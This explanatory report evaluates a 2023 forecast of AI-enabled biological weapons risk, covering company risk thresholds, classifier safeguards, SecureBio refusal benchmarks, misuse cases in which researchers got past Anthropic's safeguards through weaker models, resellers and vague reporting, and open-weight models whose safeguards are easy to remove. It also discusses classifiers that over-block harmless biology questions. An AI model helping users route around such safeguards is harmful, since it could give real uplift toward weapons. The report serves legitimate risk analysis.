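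There are good grounds for that doubt. Amodei had told Patel that specific abilities are very hard to predict. Anthropic's first policy tried to allow for this with a sixfold buffer, under which a successor up to six times a model's scale should still be safe. At the growth rates Amodei gave the Senate, the buffer would have provided between seven months and a year of warning. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer it needed. Since then, warning has depended more on expert judgment, which is slow. The MCNAIR reviewers knew of no new automated test for the novel-weapons threshold since May 2026, although Anthropic had released several models since then.

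Anthropic could answer that progress has so far been fairly smooth, as it argued in 2024 when it found that some of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer. But the ten-step table showed that smooth progress on tests is weaker reassurance than it sounds.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's policy has a similar threshold, called High, for models that can give people with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. On July 17, 2025, just before the forecast window opened, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. It treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same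 way in August.

Google's policy sets early-warning levels below the level at which it would consider a model dangerous. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer on hard problems, had reached the early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction. It added precautions while it continued to study whether the model had reached the more serious level. Within about three months, three leading companies had decided that they could no longer treat this danger as remote, though none claimed to have shown that a novice could make a weapon.

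Three such decisions are weaker evidence than three independent experiments, because the companies used similar rules and similar tests. The rules were similar partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first policy. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic* that the other companies "all followed suit." Epoch AI found that public question-and-answer tests made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's, and the same few tests were the most common. If those tests overstate how useful a model would be to an attacker, they mislead all three companies.

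The three companies' decisions are independent evidence about what models know. Each company trained its own models, so Claude's knowledge of biology was not an accident of how Anthropic trained it. The decisions are also some evidence that the companies were sincere, because the safeguards cost money. According to Amodei, Anthropic's filters account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. But all three companies treated the models' knowledge as dangerous as a precaution, so their agreement does not make the danger more certain.

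No one could closely compare the companies' judgments. OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable as Opus 4, but Epoch AI could not tell how people using o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. It also found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. The lack of a warning from those four companies in mid-2025 is therefore not evidence of how safe their models were.

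### What Amodei said later

In January 2026, halfway through the forecast window, Amodei described the danger in stronger terms than his company had. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models were close to having, or might already have, all the knowledge needed to create and release a biological weapon. He thought they were "likely now approaching the point" where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the entire process.

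He also wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The ratio of scores in the Opus 4 planning trial falls in that range. If he based his estimate on that trial, he was treating a higher score for a plan as a higher chance of carrying it out, and the two can differ enormously. The estimate may instead have come from a probability model that Anthropic has used to translate test results into real risk. He said that the measurements meant Opus 4 "needed" ASL-3, although the company had said at the time that it did not know whether the model did.

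Amodei accused skeptics of retreating from one objection to another. He wrote that in 2023 they had said everything was on Google, and that when this became untenable, they objected that models could not help with the whole process. Some people may have argued in that order, but 1a3orn made both objections in a single essay in November 2023, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had emphasized practical skill from the start. Amodei thought the best objection was that the people most likely to want a biological weapon might lack the patience to make one, even with help. He said he would bet against attacks beginning the moment they became possible.

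Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on June 10, 2026, about six weeks before the forecast window ended (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He argued that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI posed very real risks to cybersecurity, and wrote, "I believe that biological risks may soon follow."

That sentence is hard to reconcile with what he told Senator Blumenthal in 2023, that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years," because saying they may soon follow implies that they had not yet come. It fits his written testimony better, because the forecast there applied only if nobody added safeguards, and companies had since added some. He may have meant in 2026 that there had been no public demonstration of the risks in biology like the one Mythos Preview gave in hacking, while still believing that a model without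 safeguards would be dangerous.

But Anthropic was cautious in its claims even about models without safeguards. Its legislative proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said that if companies released AI systems without safeguards, "it could become substantially easier to develop biological weapons." The 2023 testimony had used "could" in much the same way about a danger two to three years away. Amodei probably thought in June 2026 that the danger was very close but somewhat behind the schedule he had given the senators. This is compatible with the even odds he gave Patel in 2023, and with a forecast that was wrong by months rather than many years.

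In the June essay, he wrote that the exact form of the risks had been unclear in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic had concluded that the right approach was to require companies to disclose their tests and safety procedures. But at the 2023 hearing, he had asked Congress for mandatory tests and audits, and for a ban on releasing models that failed. His 2026 proposal returned to roughly that position, since it would let the government block dangerous models much as it grounds unsafe aircraft. He said disclosure rules had "felt like all that was possible," so the earlier shift to disclosure may reflect what he thought Congress would accept more than any loss of confidence in the forecast.

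## Have the safeguards held, and has anyone misused the models?

Amodei's written forecast applied only if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. By the end of August 2025, a month into the forecast window, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all added some to their strongest models. Anthropic has since caught working scientists using Claude for research that could also serve a weapons program. As of early December 2026, though, nobody appears to have publicly established that AI helped with any biological attack or plot. Open-weight models most closely resemble the forecast's models without safeguards, and the best of them are only months behind the leading closed models.

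### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic activated both parts of ASL-3, a deployment standard and a security standard, in May 2025, according to the AI vendor IntuitionLabs. The deployment standard uses classifiers, monitoring and account bans to limit what users can get out of a model. The 2023 safeguards used the same methods, but with much weaker classifiers. The security standard is meant to make the model's weights harder to steal, because a thief could run the model without classifiers or monitoring. Amodei asked the Senate in 2023 to require strict security of this kind.

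Anthropic's post *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) explains how the classifiers work on Fable 5, one of the company's most capable public models. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request or a harmful answer, the user gets a reply from Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The company trains the classifier on examples based on written rules about what to allow and block. As a safety margin, it also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

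Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, because the company judged that models such as Opus 4 were far from being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could no longer rule out such help from its 2026 models, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

In the August post, Anthropic also made a stronger claim about danger than it usually does. It said Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift," meaning abilities the actor could not find anywhere else. But Anthropic did not say how skilled this actor would be, and it went on to discuss sophisticated actors and state weapons programs, so the claim is weak evidence about the less skilled people Amodei had warned the Senate about.

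### How much the safeguards block

Blocking almost all biology turned away people who wanted to understand a lab result or study for an exam. Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts, retrained the classifier, and found in its tests that the new version diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests. Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use it for their research.

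When dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1 percent of harmless requests, the number would still be about 100.

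The 85 percent reduction in fallbacks makes the model more convenient to use, but it does not show how many dangerous requests get through. For those requests, Anthropic reported only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger." The model could be just as safe as before or noticeably less safe.

The best public comparison of refusals is SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts, including 398 dangerous ones that a public model should refuse and 144 that it should answer. SecureBio gave them to 52 models from ten developers. The models refused anywhere from fewer than 10 percent of the dangerous prompts to almost all of them.

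Even with safeguards, nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75 percent. The harmless prompts that cautious models refused were usually close to the boundary with dangerous ones. Some safeguards changed within three months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing many more of the dangerous prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed.

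SecureBio still planned to test how well the models resist jailbreaks, so its scores mainly describe how they respond to direct requests. Outsiders have found that safeguards can fail in other fields. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reports such failures in four leading chatbots, including Claude.

### The five cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies concern biology. Anthropic believed no private company had published evidence of this kind about its own products. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved. None of the five cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

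| Case | The work | What the classifiers did | What concerned Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus | Blocked the requests | A military institute would do the research |
| 2 | Planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | The user hid their identity, and the research group probably had the virus |
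| 3 | A grant application for research on how certain viruses resist the immune system | Allowed it, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus | The account belonged to a reseller with links to banned accounts |
| 4 | Studying and redesigning toxins to find painkillers and other drugs | Largely allowed it | The same methods could produce harmful compounds, and a state supported the work |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Largely allowed it | The researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the substances were |

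The first case began when a classifier blocked a request in May 2026. The classifier stopped every exchange about the application, but Anthropic's staff noticed the military connection and investigated. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other AI companies.

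The classifier worked on the original request, but the platform's operator was back within days of the bans and later began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the written results.

In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The newer models would have blocked the work, so the researcher did all of it on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these models gave limited help, mostly with analyzing data and planning studies. The estimate is plausible because those models were weak by 2026 standards, but it is also the estimate that makes Anthropic's safeguards look best.

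In the third case, one of the reseller's customers used Opus 5, a stronger model, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The classifier allowed the work. An experienced scientist could have written the application without AI, so the main benefit was probably speed.

The toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Both researchers mostly described medical goals. A classifier works from the text of a request, which could be the same whether the user is developing a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and employer it has checked.

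Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a program the company is setting up with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. The first participants have enrolled. Identity checks would probably keep out an amateur with no laboratory, but they would do less to stop a respectable scientist with a hidden purpose. Anthropic pointed out that most researchers in the Soviet weapons program thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

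Some news coverage went well beyond the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons," and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* made a similar claim in its headline. Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and said the cases were not evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* was closer to Anthropic's report and described research that could aid weapons development.

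The cases show that professional scientists, some with military or state connections, will break Anthropic's rules to use its models for sensitive research. This is closer to Matheny's 2023 warning about highly skilled people than to Amodei's warning about how many people could carry out an attack. None of the five cases involved a beginner trying to make a weapon.

This is weak evidence that no beginner tried. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and an amateur whom a classifier stopped at the first question might not have qualified. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but it looked only at institutions linked to adversarial states, so it would not have found a lone amateur.

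### Attacks and plots

Prosecutors have brought at least two cases involving biological toxins since the forecast window closed. In September 2026, *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that India's counterterrorism agency had charged a doctor and two other men over an alleged plot. In October, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon* (Phillips, 2026) reported an indictment for possession of a toxin. Neither case has an established link to AI, though evidence could still emerge at trial.

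Terrorists do use chatbots for other kinds of attack. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, an October 2026 analysis from a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also describes interviews in which Boko Haram militants told Cambridge researchers they used chatbots a lot, including to improve their explosives. So a lack of interest in AI cannot explain why biological cases are not known. Attackers may find explosives easier than biological weapons, with or without a chatbot.

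The absence of a biological attack is still poor evidence about what the models can do, because such attacks were very rare before AI. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point, concludes that since September 11, 2001, terrorists have "only experimented with crude WMD of low lethality." Even if a model supplied all the missing knowledge, years might pass before someone with the motive also had the practical skill and the materials.

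Three years without a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute initially put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched top virologists. The chance of three years without one is 99.1 percent at the lower rate and 95.6 percent at the higher rate, so this outcome is almost as likely if AI has made the risk five times as high as if AI has not changed it.

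Smaller attacks would provide evidence sooner. If AI were causing two publicly known biological attacks a year, the chance of seeing none in the 16 months since July 2025 would be only about 7 percent. The lack of known attacks therefore counts against the idea that attacks would begin in large numbers as soon as models became capable enough. Amodei has said he would also bet against such a sudden wave.

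The safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. If leading models could help a beginner but their classifiers blocked that help, the news would look the same as if the models could not help at all. Models without reliable safeguards are a better test of whether AI can help a beginner.

### Open-weight models

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that open-weight models can have safeguards, but that these are much easier to remove than a closed model's. The report adds that many users won't have the skill or motive to remove them, so the risk comes mainly from a few determined people.

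By August 2025, the gap between open and closed models was already small in one important part of biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human experts' score.

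The strongest open model in June 2026 was probably GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a graduate-level test of biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent, compared with 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5 for GPT-5.5. Scores that close to the maximum can hide real differences in ability. On a set of science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and Mythos Preview scored 83.

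CAISI did not publish a separate score for ability in biology. The nonprofit SaferAI tested biological tasks and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI estimated a similar gap in general, with the best open models trailing the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The true gap is probably longer, because Epoch AI used a generous definition of catching up and closed developers hold back some of their strongest models.

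Safeguards on open models are much further behind. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. In CAISI's tests, it answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. In SecureBio's comparison, even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts.

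Better refusals would not solve the problem, since users can remove them. Developers could instead try to filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, or train the model in ways that make later tampering harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says both methods need more research, and that reliable defenses are less well studied for open models than for closed ones.

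Closed models may also be helping open ones catch up. Anthropic said in its September report that, since February, it had disrupted further attempts by seven Chinese laboratories to covertly train their own models on Claude's answers, which it calls illicit distillation. It also found that copying a leading model's reasoning could help another model gain dangerous abilities in biology, even when the copied conversations contained little biology. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but the finding is plausible because a model that reasons better is usually better at biology too.

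SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available. Anthropic's first case suggests this is slightly too pessimistic. Those scientists broke rules to reach American models when they could have downloaded a Chinese one, so they must have thought the American models were better by enough to justify the effort. A beginner might be less able to tell the difference, or care less about it.

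In 2023, Amodei thought the largest open models posed limited risks but were on "a very dangerous path." He was right that they would keep improving. In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High risk in biology. GLM-5.2, an open model released about six weeks before the forecast window closed, was roughly as capable overall as a newer version of GPT-5. If it was also as capable in biology, anyone could download a model that a leading American company would have released only with extra safeguards.

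It is still unknown whether such a model could take a beginner through the whole process. OpenAI's High rating was a precaution, and there seems to be no published wet-lab trial with an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observed in February that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Anthropic treated Mythos 5, released in June 2026, as having reached its known-weapons threshold. If open models trail by four to six months in biology, as they seem to in general, one should match Mythos 5 around the end of 2026, and its developer will be unable to recall it.
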